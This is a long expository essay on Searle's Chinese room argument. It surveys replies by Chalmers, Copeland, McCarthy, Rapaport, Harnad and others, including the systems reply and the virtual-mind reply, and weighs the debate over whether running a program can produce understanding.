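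Searle was right that Maxwell was in a much better position than the defenders of strong AI. Maxwell could name the quantity that was too low in the dark room, and he had calculated that his waves would travel at about the measured speed of light. In 1990, nobody could name a feature of the Chinese room's program that would produce meaning if there were enough of it. The Churchlands themselves wrote that how the brain manages meaning was still unknown. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to believe strong AI, but it isn't the "simple and decisive refutation" Searle had promised.

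Accused of begging the question, Searle admitted that he had not spent much time arguing for axiom 3. He took it as a logical truth and thought that anyone who tried to imagine the opposite would run into inconsistencies. Suppose that some undetectable thinking is going on in the room. Searle argued that it would not be Chinese thinking just because the programmers spoke Chinese. The operator might get bored and treat the symbols as chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window might interpret them as stock-market predictions. Since the symbols can be interpreted in endless ways, Searle concluded that they have no meaning of their own.

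He had raised a hard question about what gives a symbol one meaning instead of another, but he had not found an inconsistency. The question is also hard to answer for people. An eavesdropper could treat Searle's English conversation as a code for chess moves, and Searle would still mean what he said. In Hauser's example, nobody doubts in practice that "cherry" refers to cherries in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet, any more than in the farmer's conversation, but philosophers find it as hard to explain how the farmer's thoughts refer to cherries as how the spreadsheet does. Searle would answer that the spreadsheet gets its meaning from the farmer, whose thoughts don't get theirs from anyone else. This may well be true, but it is a substantial claim about minds and computers, not a truth of logic.

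### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Hauser also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, where he regretted that people mostly discussed the story, although Searle had emphasized the derivation since 1984. His main criticism is that Searle used "strong AI" for two different claims, that computers really do think and that thinking is essentially computation.

The ambiguity matters because Searle contrasted strong AI with weak AI, which Hauser understood as the view that computers merely simulate thought. Readers may then reason that one of the two must be true, that the Chinese room refutes strong AI, and that computers therefore only simulate thought. This inference is invalid because Searle has at most refuted the claim that thinking is essentially computation. If thinking requires something besides computation, computers might have that too, and their apparently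 intelligent behaviour would still be evidence that they do. The inference also fails on Searle's own definition of weak AI, which someone can accept whether or not computers think.

Searle did warn readers against this mistake, repeating his point from 1980 that a computer can think. But at the end of the article he compared thinking to reaching the goal line in American football, and wrote that the computer "doesn't even get started." Axioms 1 to 3 imply only that running a program is not enough for thinking. To show that computers don't think, Searle would also have to show that they have nothing else that would be enough.

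## Whether a running program has only syntax

Searle's first axiom, that programs are formal, is easiest to accept for a program that nobody is running. A printout of SAM on a shelf is a string of marks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett commented that a program on a shelf can't cause anything, not even simple addition, so it is no surprise that it can't cause a mind. Strong AI is a claim about implementations, the physical processes that carry programs out. When a computer runs SAM, the voltage in one circuit changes the voltage in another, and eventually letters appear on a screen. Hauser used the difference between a stored and a running program to attack axiom 1, and other critics made it their main reply to the whole derivation.

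### Recipes and crumbly cakes

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), parodied Searle's derivation with an argument that comes to this:

1. A recipe is a piece of syntax.
2. Syntax is not enough to make anything crumbly.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with one about cakes: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The first premise is true of the words on a recipe card, the second is plausible because no rewording will make the card crumbly, and nobody disputes the third. But the conclusion is false, because people make cakes by following recipes. The mistake is that the first premise is about recipes and the conclusion is about carrying them out, which involves flour, butter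 and a hot oven. Chalmers thought Searle had made the same mistake by starting with programs, which are purely formal, and drawing a conclusion about running them.

Searle could answer that a recipe lists its ingredients, whereas a program can run even on Weizenbaum's stones and toilet paper. Chalmers's distinction between two kinds of properties helps here. Some properties, like being a hurricane, depend partly on what a thing is made of, so a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. Others depend only on how a thing's parts affect one another, so a computer that simulates a causal loop does contain one.

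Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows that Searle can't get from "programs are syntactic" to "running a program is not enough for a mind" without saying something about the running. Chalmers found axiom 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, plausible for static symbols but much less so for a running program. The parody doesn't show that running a program can produce a mind. A simulated hurricane isn't wet, though a simulated causal loop is a real causal loop. Crumbliness looks more like the hurricane's wetness, and Chalmers had separate arguments that minds are more like the loop.

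### Instructions that make things happen

Margaret Boden (1988) argued in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* that any program has a little meaning, a "toehold in semantics", because its symbols have procedural consequences. They make the machine fetch something from memory, compare two strings or jump to another line. She compared the running computer to the operator reading his English rule book rather than to the operator looking at Chinese. To follow an instruction such as "go to rule 4", he has to understand at least that instruction.

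In 2002, the philosopher John Haugeland similarly argued that we can understand a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor "as responding to the program prescriptions as meaningful". On his view, the operation symbols have meaning for the system because the processor does what they specify.

Searle had an answer to both in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), where he contrasted a person doing long division with a machine doing it. The person consciously follows the rules, and this explains what they write down. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all", though its designers have built it to behave exactly as if it were. Making something happen also doesn't seem to require understanding, since few people would say that a lamp understands the switch that turns it on.

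Even if Boden and Haugeland are right, the meaning they found is very limited. An instruction to jump to line 5 might mean something to a processor, but it isn't about hamburgers, as the Chinese questions are. Haugeland himself thought genuine intelligence requires much more, including a capacity for commitment in how one lives, which he identified with love.

### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle gave *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* as an address to the American Philosophical Association in March 1990, two months after the Scientific American article. He thought the Chinese room had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. He now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, an argument he said he should have seen ten years earlier.

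A computer contains only things that people treat as 0s and 1s, not the 0s and 1s of Turing's theory themselves. The philosopher Ned Block had described circuits in which a convention assigns one digit to 4 volts and the other to 7 volts, and said that equivalent gates could be built from cats, mice and cheese. Searle contrasted this with carburettors, which can be brass or steel but can't be made of just any material, because they have to produce a particular physical effect. On the standard definition, the only physical requirement on a computer is that someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states and to the changes between them.

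It seemed to follow that anything is a digital computer. Searle said that the wall behind him "is right now implementing the Wordstar program" (a word processor of the time), because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. If this is right, strong AI either has no content or implies that walls have minds.

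Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. He rested his case on an argument he considered deeper, that computation exists only relative to an observer, and Preston accordingly treats the two arguments separately. Searle compared computers to chairs. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but an object functions as a chair only if someone uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, a physical state is a computational state only if someone gives it that role. He concluded that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense and so is not even false. In The New York Review of Books he was more cautious, writing that nobody had given the claim a clear sense yet but that someone might.

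### Why the wall fails

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument in 1988 that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple type. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) disputed Putnam's argument at length and Searle's more briefly.

A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can keep track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. A 1 switches it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is. We can treat a wall as receiving the same inputs by counting a minute with a knock as a 1 and a minute without one as a 0. The wall's molecules are never in exactly the same arrangement twice, so we can give each successive arrangement its own label, w0, w1 and so on.

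| Minute | Input | Machine's state afterwards | Wall's arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Even | w0 |
| 1 | 1 (knock) | Odd | w1 |
| 2 | 1 (knock) | Even | w2 |
| 3 | 0 (silence) | Even | w3 |
| 4 | 1 (knock) | Odd | w4 |

If "Even" means that the wall is in w0, w2 or w3, and "Odd" means that it is in w1 or w4, then the wall has gone through the same states as the machine and seems to have counted the knocks.

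But if nobody had knocked in the first minute, the machine would have stayed in Even. If the knock makes no difference to the wall, the wall would still have reached w1, which counts as Odd rather than Even. If the knock does make a difference, the wall would have reached an arrangement on neither list. Nothing about the wall makes it go to Even when there is no knock. The changes that did occur were also unreliable, since a passing lorry could have shaken the molecules into a different arrangement.

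Chalmers therefore required an implementation to support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. For every rule in the program, it must be true that if the system were in the specified state and received the specified input, it would go into the right next state. An electronic circuit built to track odd and even passes this test, but the wall doesn't. Block, Haugeland and Georges Rey gave Searle much the same answer in 2002. Haugeland added that symbols require some process that can reliably write them and read them back, so a chance pattern in a wall contains no symbols.

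We also had to work out the machine's states before we could write the two lists, which is suspicious. The online essay *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes this point with whole numbers. Someone could match the steps of any computation to 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this would only number the steps of a computation already done.

Chalmers himself showed that the test is still too easy to pass. Suppose the wall has a part that records every knock and every silence. Each possible history then leaves the wall in a different state, so we can put every history with an odd number of knocks on the Odd list in advance. This makes all the counterfactuals true. Given such a memory and a dial, a device that always prints 0 would likewise count as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and prints 0 whatever it finds.

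To block this, Chalmers turned to programs whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. For a program with a thousand parts, each with ten possible values, he put the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would qualify at less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>)<sup>10<sup>1000</sup></sup>. The recording trick now requires every region to keep a record of all the others. With only three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger after a hundred steps. Chalmers thought his definition should exclude even these impossibly large systems, but he left open how to do so.

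### Do unused possibilities matter?

It may seem odd that having a mind should depend on things that never happen. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period any open physical system goes through the series of states that a given program goes through on one particular run. Chalmers discussed a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Cutting a connection in a part of the system that is currently idle makes some counterfactuals false but changes nothing that actually happens, so it is hard to believe that the cut could end an experience.

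Chalmers replied that a wind-up toy could go through the same series of states as a person and would still not be a cognitive system, because it could not have done anything else. This is convincing for understanding, because someone who would have given the same answers whatever they were asked has not understood the questions. It is less convincing for consciousness, and Chalmers admitted that Maudlin's argument needed a separate treatment.

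Chalmers also conceded that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense, because most systems run more than one program at once and an observer chooses which to describe. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, regards this as a serious difficulty for the view that running the right program is sufficient for a mind. Chalmers still holds that whether a given system runs a given program is an objective question.

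Chalmers's account of causes does not directly answer Searle's comparison with chairs, because Searle could accept all of it and still deny that the causes amount to computation. He allowed that we might discover a pattern in his brain that matched the text editor vi. But it is unclear why his denial should trouble a supporter of strong AI. Even if a tree stump is a chair only because we treat it as one, it can hold a person's weight regardless of how we treat it. Similarly, if the causal pattern is objective, strong AI can be a claim about that pattern, whether or not we call it computation.

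Searle objected that the pattern has no effects of its own, because the physical medium causes everything that happens. He pointed out that physiologists who want to understand a frog's vision study its nerve cells and don't ask which program the frog is running. He also argued that because physics does not define syntax, syntax depends on observers. Rey rejected this inference, and one of Searle's own examples supports Rey. Physics does not define pumps either, yet Searle took it as a plain fact that hearts pump blood.

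The new argument also creates a problem for the old one. If syntax exists only relative to an observer, then a running computer has voltages and their effects but no syntax of its own, so it can't be true that syntax is all it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a toaster. If a light square counts as 0 and a dark square as 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but nobody worries about how it gets "from syntax to breakfast". Perhaps a computer, too, would need to get its meaning from causes rather than syntax, which Axiom 3 doesn't rule out.

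### Meaning from relations among symbols

Conceptual role semantics is a theory of how that might happen, in which a symbol gets its meaning from its connections to other symbols in the same system. For example, a computer's internal state might represent kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored pictures of typical kiwis. The state for "flightless" might combine a symbol for "not" with one for "able to fly". These links are causal, so activating one state tends to activate others or affects which conclusions the system draws. The theory doesn't require the system to be made of any particular material.

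The computer scientist William Rapaport took this idea furthest in his theory of syntactic semantics. People usually think of semantics as a relation between symbols and the things they stand for. Rapaport argues in *Semantics as Syntax* (2017) that if a system also has internal representations of those things, the relation holds between two sets of items inside the system. He counts any such internal relation as syntax, so on his view the right kind of syntax is enough for understanding. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025), he therefore classes conceptual role semantics as a theory of syntax, despite its name.

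Rapaport's favourite example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. She learned language when she connected the letters of "water", spelled into one hand, with the water running over the other. In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, Rapaport (2018) defends his account of this case against a critic. On his account, the feel of the spelling and the feel of the water were both states of Keller's nervous system, so she came to understand the word by linking one internal state to another.

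Searle replies to such theories that adding more symbols does not add meaning. In 1989 he wrote that symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". Suppose the rule book links 几维鸟 to 鸟 and to 不会飞. The operator can follow these links, and thousands of others, without finding out that 几维鸟 refers to a flightless bird.

Rapaport's theory handles the operator well. The operator already has a concept of a bird, but the rule book never connects 鸟 to it. On Rapaport's theory, understanding the word requires exactly that connection, so the theory correctly implies that the operator doesn't understand it. It is harder to explain what would make the system's own concept a concept of birds. A state linked to "bird" and "flightless" fits emus as well as kiwis. More links would narrow the choice, but it is hard to see how internal links alone could guarantee that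 the whole network is about birds and not something else with the same structure. Jerome Wakefield has defended computational theories of meaning against the charge that they offend intuition, but he thinks they suffer from this kind of indeterminacy. Some philosophers, including Block, have therefore combined conceptual roles with causal links to the outside world.

Rapaport points out that a description of the brain at the lowest level would mention only neurons firing, yet almost everyone agrees that those firings somehow produce meaning. Searle agreed that they do, but he attributed this to the biology of neurons rather than the pattern of connections between them.

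## The systems reply and the memorised rule book

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the operator understands no Chinese. But he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stock of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper for his calculations, and they think this whole system understands the stories. They see the operator much like a single neuron, which nobody expects to understand English even though people do.

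According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey wrote in 1986 that the operator is just the system's central processing unit, the part that fetches and carries out a computer's instructions. A processor without a program or memory can't answer questions about hamburgers. Supporters of strong AI had credited the programmed computer, not its processor, with understanding.

Searle labelled this reply "Berkeley", after his university. According to the encyclopedia, he associated it with Yale, but in the 1980 article "Yale" appears beside the robot reply and the other-minds reply. The systems reply became very popular, and Damper thought that many, perhaps most, artificial intelligence researchers considered it decisive. Damper's students were especially drawn to a variant in which any intelligence in the room is in the manual, since a knowledgeable engineer compiled it.

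### Getting rid of the room

Searle answered by supposing that the operator memorises the rules and the Chinese symbols and does all the calculations mentally, so that the whole system is in his head. He can then leave the room and work outdoors. Anyone could memorise the four toy rules about the burnt hamburger in an afternoon. If someone in the street showed the operator the strip 他吃了汉堡吗, he would recall that the story contained 焦 and write 没吃, without knowing that he was discussing food.

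Searle argued that the operator still understands no Chinese. Every part of the system is now inside him, so he concluded that the system can't understand any either.

No real person could memorise a rule book good enough for unrestricted conversation, so in The New York Review of Books Searle gave the operator "a super memory and a super intelligence". He was reviewing *The Mind's I*, edited by Dennett and the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had objected that no normal human being could memorise the rules. Searle agreed but thought this irrelevant, because his point was that syntax alone doesn't produce semantics.

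Searle was embarrassed to give even this much of an answer. He thought only someone in the grip of an ideology could believe that "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might understand Chinese when the person didn't. Hofstadter and Dennett attacked him for dismissing the rest of the system as "a few slips of paper", and he complained that they had made the quotation up. His actual phrase, "bits of paper", is only slightly less dismissive, and it makes the reply sound sillier than it is, since the rule book would have to be enormous. Searle did, however, mention a large ledger and "data banks" when he first stated the reply.

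The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Searle's answer with a later idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook, and argued that the notebook can serve as part of his memory. If putting information into a notebook can preserve an ability, then memorising a notebook should transfer whatever ability the larger system had. The operator memorises everything and still doesn't understand Chinese, which suggests that the room didn't either. But Otto can read his notebook, while the operator can recite the Chinese in his rule book without being able to read it, so it is less clear that he should gain everything the system had.

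### Can a part do what the person can't?

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland examined the logic of both versions and argued that the original is invalid, because it moves from a premise about the operator to a conclusion about the system. He compared it to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because one of its cleaners never has. He did not claim that the system understands Chinese, and he thought a system running SAM would not.

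Damper found the comparison with companies unhelpful, because company law creates organisations that can own things and act in their own right. He also doubted that Copeland's point differed from the systems reply, if that reply says only that the system *could* understand. But a critic needs evidence to claim that the room does understand Chinese, and needs only to find the gap in Searle's argument to claim that he hasn't excluded it.

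Copeland accepted that the memorised version is valid once it includes two further premises:

1. The system is part of the operator.
2. If the operator can't understand Chinese, then no part of him can.

Searle's inference that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the operator doesn't is an instance of a general principle, that if a person can't do something, no part of the person can do it. Searle would not need this principle if the operator and the system were identical. But they differ, since the operator spoke English before he saw the rule book and would still exist if he forgot it. Searle himself described the system as "just a part of him."

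The principle is false as a general claim. A man can't fit into a shoebox, but one of his kidneys can. Copeland's counterexamples are closer to the mental case. In one, AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man sees the formulas and proofs appear on a screen but doesn't understand them, so part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

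Searle could insist that the man can prove them after all, despite his denials. But then the operator's denial that he understands Chinese would not be evidence that he doesn't, and Searle's argument relies on that denial.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland used a more ordinary example in *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View* (2002). Modules in our brains solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics, so that we can catch cricket balls. Very few people who can catch a ball could solve one on paper.

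This example avoids the kidnappers, whom Damper called "wildly imaginative and totally implausible", but Searle has an answer. He denied that a machine doing long division literally follows rules, and he could likewise deny that anything in the brain literally solves equations. On his view, the neurons just behave in ways that mathematicians can describe with equations.

Searle might also limit the principle to understanding and similar mental states. Copeland saw no argument for this restriction. He pointed out that Searle, in a dispute with Dennett, had been willing to say that his brain understands English, so Searle had no general objection to the idea that part of a person understands something.

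Suppose surgeons keep a Chinese speaker's brain alive in the operator's abdomen and connect it to a keyboard and screen. Searle thought that brains produce understanding, so he should agree that this one understands Chinese. But the operator would know nothing about its conversations, so the principle fails even for understanding. Searle could say that the second brain is inside the operator but not part of him. He would then need to explain why a memorised program counts as part of him when a living brain connected to his blood supply does not.

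None of these cases shows that a memorised program would understand anything. They show that the operator's ignorance does not rule it out.

Causey, in *A Critique of Pure Computation*, tried to close the gap in Searle's argument by applying the Chinese room to the operator's parts as well. If a critic says that some subsystem in the operator understands Chinese, we imagine that subsystem following rules as the operator did, and conclude that it doesn't understand either. If the critic then appeals to a part of the subsystem, we do the same again, until we reach parts that have no parts of their own.

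The difficulty arises at the first step inwards, from the operator to the supposed subsystem inside him. Searle's original case is persuasive because the operator speaks English and can tell us that the Chinese means nothing to him. The supposed subsystem speaks only Chinese. If we ask whether it understands, it will say that it does, but Searle has already told us not to trust its answers. Causey can imagine an English speaker doing the subsystem's work, but this creates another operator with another possible subsystem and doesn't show whether the first subsystem understands.

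### Programs that run other programs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist whose remark about thermostats Searle had criticised, thought one sentence was enough to refute the argument. McCarthy (1990) argues in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* that Searle "confuses the mental qualities of one computational process" with those of another process that the first is interpreting.

An interpreter is a program that reads the instructions of another program and carries them out one at a time. Suppose a chess program runs on one. The interpreter has instructions for adding numbers, comparing them and jumping to another line, but none about chess. If we want to know why the chess program sacrificed its queen, we look at its own instructions. The interpreter's lack of chess instructions doesn't show that the chess program lacks them too.

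McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, applied this to the memorised rule book. He argued that the man who has learned the rules is running an interpreter, and should not expect to share the knowledge of the process he carries out, just as an interpreter does not share the knowledge in a chess program. McCarthy called the two processes Man1 and Man2, and said that Man2 knows Chinese. He joked that if people ordinarily ran several independent mental processes, we might have to say that Searle3 wrote the article over the objections of Searle1 and Searle2.

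John Haugeland made a similar criticism in 2002. He thought Searle was asking what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce *another* mind. Haugeland considered the answer irrelevant, because Searle would be only the implementer. Boden had noted in 1988 that the story encourages this mistake by putting a conscious person in the processor's place. An ordinary processor has no point of view for us to adopt, so we are less tempted to judge the whole computer by its processor.

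The comparison with interpreters explains how the operator could be ignorant of something that the process he runs knows, but it doesn't show that the process knows anything. McCarthy's one-sentence refutation describes the second process as one "that understands Chinese", which is what Searle denied. The chess case doesn't help, because Searle would say that the chess program doesn't know anything about bishops either.

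Searle's opponents could also use one of his concessions. In a thought experiment he discussed in his review, the connections between a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons break, but a tiny, lightning-fast demon in her head makes each connection in the right order. Searle thought she would obviously understand Chinese if the demon fully restored her brain's powers. Hofstadter and Dennett believed this committed him to the systems reply, because the demon need not understand the conversation.

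Searle denied it, explaining that the woman still has a brain with its specific causal powers, whereas defenders of the systems reply think that a system made of any substance could understand. This is a real difference between the cases, but it means Searle can't treat the ignorance of whoever carries out the steps as decisive, because the demon may be just as ignorant as the operator. He has to rely instead on the claim that brains have causal powers that programs lack.

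### What the Chinese subsystem knows

Searle considered a version of the reply on which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, that have little to do with each other. He answered that they are "not even remotely alike." The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, and that it is answering questions. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle added that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that moves meaningless symbols around according to rules written in English.

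The operator's English works very differently from his Chinese. If he is hungry, he can use his English to ask for a hamburger. His Chinese program might produce a perfect order for one, but he wouldn't know that he had ordered it, and seeing a hamburger wouldn't lead him to write 汉堡. Critics who think words get their meaning through perception and action can accept all of this and propose putting the program in a robot instead of a room.

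However, Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem covers only what the operator knows about it, namely which shape follows which. The operator would give the same description even if the subsystem did understand Chinese, just as someone reading a list of neuron firings in Searle's brain would find nothing about restaurants. So Searle can't use it to show that the subsystem understands nothing. He needs the further claim that handling symbols by shape never amounts to understanding, which is the third axiom again.

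### Stomachs and ciphers

Searle also thought the systems reply implies that far too many things have minds. If a system understands because it has inputs, outputs and a program in between, he saw no way to exclude the stomach, which takes in food and can be described as processing information. He expected critics to answer that Chinese writing is information and food is not. He argued that neither contains any information for the operator. The programmers interpret the Chinese symbols, and they could interpret the products of the operator's digestion as well.

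Searle thought any science of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and adding machines don't. He considered it fatal for a theory of the mind not to distinguish minds from livers, because such a theory leaves out what it was supposed to explain.

This is the weakest of Searle's four answers. According to strong AI, a system understands if it runs the *right* program, so it doesn't matter that a stomach runs some program or other. For the stomach to count as running the Chinese program, someone would have to match its states to the program's, as Searle later did with his wall. Chalmers requires that the system would also have responded correctly to other inputs, which rules out the stomach too, because nothing in digestion would have changed in the right way if the question had been about the bill.

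McCarthy's letter gives another reason to doubt that we can interpret anything as we please. He was answering Searle's claim that someone could read the room's symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions. Suppose a reader decides that the character for "dog" means IBM. It must still mean IBM the next time it appears, so the reader has to find meanings for the characters around it that fit both sentences, and the scheme soon fails. McCarthy pointed out that a simple substitution cipher in English generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters, and he thought a few hundred characters would surely be enough for Chinese.

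Someone could invent a language in which the whole conversation is a stock-market forecast, but McCarthy argued that the description of that language would almost certainly be as long as the text itself and would keep growing with the conversation. Anyone who interprets a stomach's activity as a Chinese conversation would likewise have to put nearly all of the conversation into the code used to interpret it.

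Searle's objection does require supporters of the systems reply to say which programs produce understanding. If their only criterion is that the program can pass for a Chinese speaker, they are back to judging understanding by behaviour.

### Who is begging the question?

Searle's main complaint about the systems reply was that it assumed what it needed to prove. The only reason he could find for believing that a subsystem in the man understood Chinese was that the man's answers would fool native speakers. But the story was meant to show that something can pass this test without understanding, so his critics can't take passing it as proof of understanding. Some critics did argue this way, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2002 that if the system appears able to understand Chinese, "it would have to, indeed, understand Chinese."

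Shaffer agreed with Searle on this point and distinguished two forms of the reply. In one, the critic says the operator does know Chinese in some sense, so Searle's story contradicts itself. In the other, the critic says the operator doesn't know Chinese but the room does. Shaffer thought both beg the question. The critic's only reason for crediting the operator or the room with understanding is that the symbol handling has the same structure as a native speaker's, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

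Shaffer's own objection was about a possible world where meaning emerges from rich enough syntax, and he regarded it as a stronger form of the systems reply that avoids this fault. Nute (2011) answered in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids* that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise (the range of possible situations it covers).

The scope matters because Searle can accept Shaffer's world if he claims only that syntax fails to produce meaning in at least one possible world. But he still has to show that his own story describes a world in which the right program runs and neither the system nor any part of it understands. Neither Shaffer's example nor a correction about scope settles that.

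Copeland's objection avoids the charge of begging the question in a simpler way, because he pointed to a missing step in Searle's reasoning and took no position on whether the step's conclusion is true.

### A reason to believe in the subsystem

Harnad gave the best defence of Searle's answer, the memorised rule book, which he considered decisive against the systems reply. A critic who rejects it has to suppose that memorising and manipulating a great many meaningless symbols would either make Searle consciously understand Chinese or produce a second conscious being in his head without his noticing. Nothing else we know about memorisation suggests that it has such effects. Harnad remarked that even creationism could survive with ad hoc speculations like these.

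"Ad hoc" is a little unfair. Supporters of strong AI had always held that anything running the right program would understand, so the memorised case follows from their theory and wasn't added later to save it. But Harnad is right that this consequence is startling and that they had no separate evidence for it. He conceded that such speculations show that the argument is "not a proof", but he thought Searle's conclusion remained "the only plausible prediction based on what we know".

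Harnad also saw that the argument depends on understanding being conscious. The operator can tell us with authority that he isn't aware of understanding Chinese, but not that he doesn't understand it unconsciously. A critic could therefore say that he does. Harnad admitted that Searle had no defence against this, but didn't think Searle needed one. We may say that someone "knows" a phone number because their fingers can dial it when they can't recall it. But exchanging letters for a lifetime without consciously understanding any of them would be more like sleepwalking, and Harnad thought it was definitely not what we mean by understanding a language.

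McCarthy came closest to offering a reason other than behaviour. In a draft of his letter, he imagined a scientist observing the memory of a computer that is conversing in Chinese. The scientist matches some of the memory structures to Chinese characters, and others to statements about the world, the state of the conversation and the system's goals. Suppose these matches make sense of most of what the system does, assuming it does whatever it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thought a substantially different set of matches would be extremely unlikely to work equally well, about as unlikely as all the air in a room collecting at one end.

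Evidence of this kind would distinguish a system that keeps track of who ate what from one that merely looks up stored replies, even if both gave the same answers. It would also count against Searle's claim that the subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which. But it would not have persuaded him. An inscription in a lost language may also have only one sensible reading, and the stone it is carved on doesn't understand it. McCarthy himself said that adding that the system "really has" the beliefs was optional, though he thought we have no better basis for attributing beliefs to each other.

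The burden of proof therefore depends on what each side claims. Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI, so he has to rule out understanding anywhere in the system. The operator's failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule it out, even after the operator has memorised the rule book, and a critic who only points this out doesn't have to prove anything more. But a critic who says that the room *does* understand Chinese has to explain why, and can't just point to the quality of its answers, because Searle granted from the start that they would be perfect.

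## The virtual-mind reply

Some critics of Searle suggested that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the whole system, and that this mind would understand Chinese. They disagreed with defenders of the systems reply, who have to say that the man, the rule book and the paper together understand Chinese.

"Virtual" is a computing term for things that exist only because a program is running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of characters in video games. A character might be clever and speak Chinese, even though the console running the game isn't clever and doesn't speak any language. If someone switches the console off, the character is gone but the console is still there.

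The virtual-mind reply changes what strong AI has to claim. The short refutation of strong AI began with the premise that the right program makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. A defender of virtual minds can agree that the operator runs the program without learning Chinese, but answer that strong AI never needed that premise. It needs only the claim that running the program creates understanding, no matter who or what understands. Searle had some excuse for the stronger wording, since Schank had written that the computer understands.

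### A passenger in the operator's head

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested a version of the virtual-mind reply in his 1980 comment on Searle's article that introduced the Chinese Room argument. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex also suggested a version in their comment on the article.

Minsky thought that ordinary minds already consist of many parts that interpret one another, often wrongly. If one part merely did the routine work that produced another, he supposed that each would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales. He therefore found it unsurprising that the host couldn't follow the Chinese. Searle replied that understanding requires some part of a mind to attach meanings to symbols. He thought the room showed that handling symbols never does this by itself, but his critics thought it had failed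 to show that.

Sloman and Croucher accused Searle of assuming, without argument, that no other mind could depend on his mental processes without his knowing. They thought that if he faithfully carried out a suitable program, mental processes would occur that he couldn't recognise. If the rules also used what he saw around him, this other mind, the "passenger", could learn about him from his behaviour and other people's remarks without his noticing.

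However, Sloman and Croucher held that handling symbols amounts to understanding only if it belongs to a larger system of beliefs, motives and decisions. The operator doesn't run home when he receives the news, in Chinese, that his house is on fire. They thought that no program of the time met this condition, so they agreed with Searle that SAM didn't understand stories.

McCarthy (1980) had the same thought that spring. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he called the operator Mr Hyde and the process Hyde carries out Dr Jekyll, a pair much like his later Man1 and Man2. He too attached a condition, writing that Jekyll understands Chinese "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met".

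Tim Maudlin took up the reply in 1989, in a paper mainly about whether a computer made of water troughs could be conscious. He wrote that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning two separate minds existing at once. Searle had answered Minsky's version of this possibility in 1980, but Maudlin thought that he had never answered it adequately. In 1996 Chalmers described the room as containing "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". On his view, the organisation of the operator's brain gives rise to the operator's experiences, and the quite different organisation of the symbols would give rise to the Chinese speaker's. Chalmers compared the operator to a demon who only helps the causal process along, so that his own state of mind is irrelevant. The philosopher David Cole gave the most developed arguments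 that the Chinese speaker would have to be someone other than the operator.

### Whose breakfast?

Cole, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the Chinese room, complained that Searle had never described the conversation in enough detail. SAM answered a few questions about a customer in a restaurant, and answers of that kind reveal very little about whoever gives them. But Searle meant his conclusion to apply to any program, including one that could talk about anything, and people talking freely soon ask each other personal questions. Cole's first argument comes to this:

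1. People outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?"
2. The answers don't express the operator's beliefs, memories or tastes, and these play no part in producing them.
3. If running the program creates a mind that understands the questions, it has the beliefs, memories and tastes that the answers express.
4. So this mind, if it exists, is not the operator's.
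5. So the operator's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the program creates no understanding.

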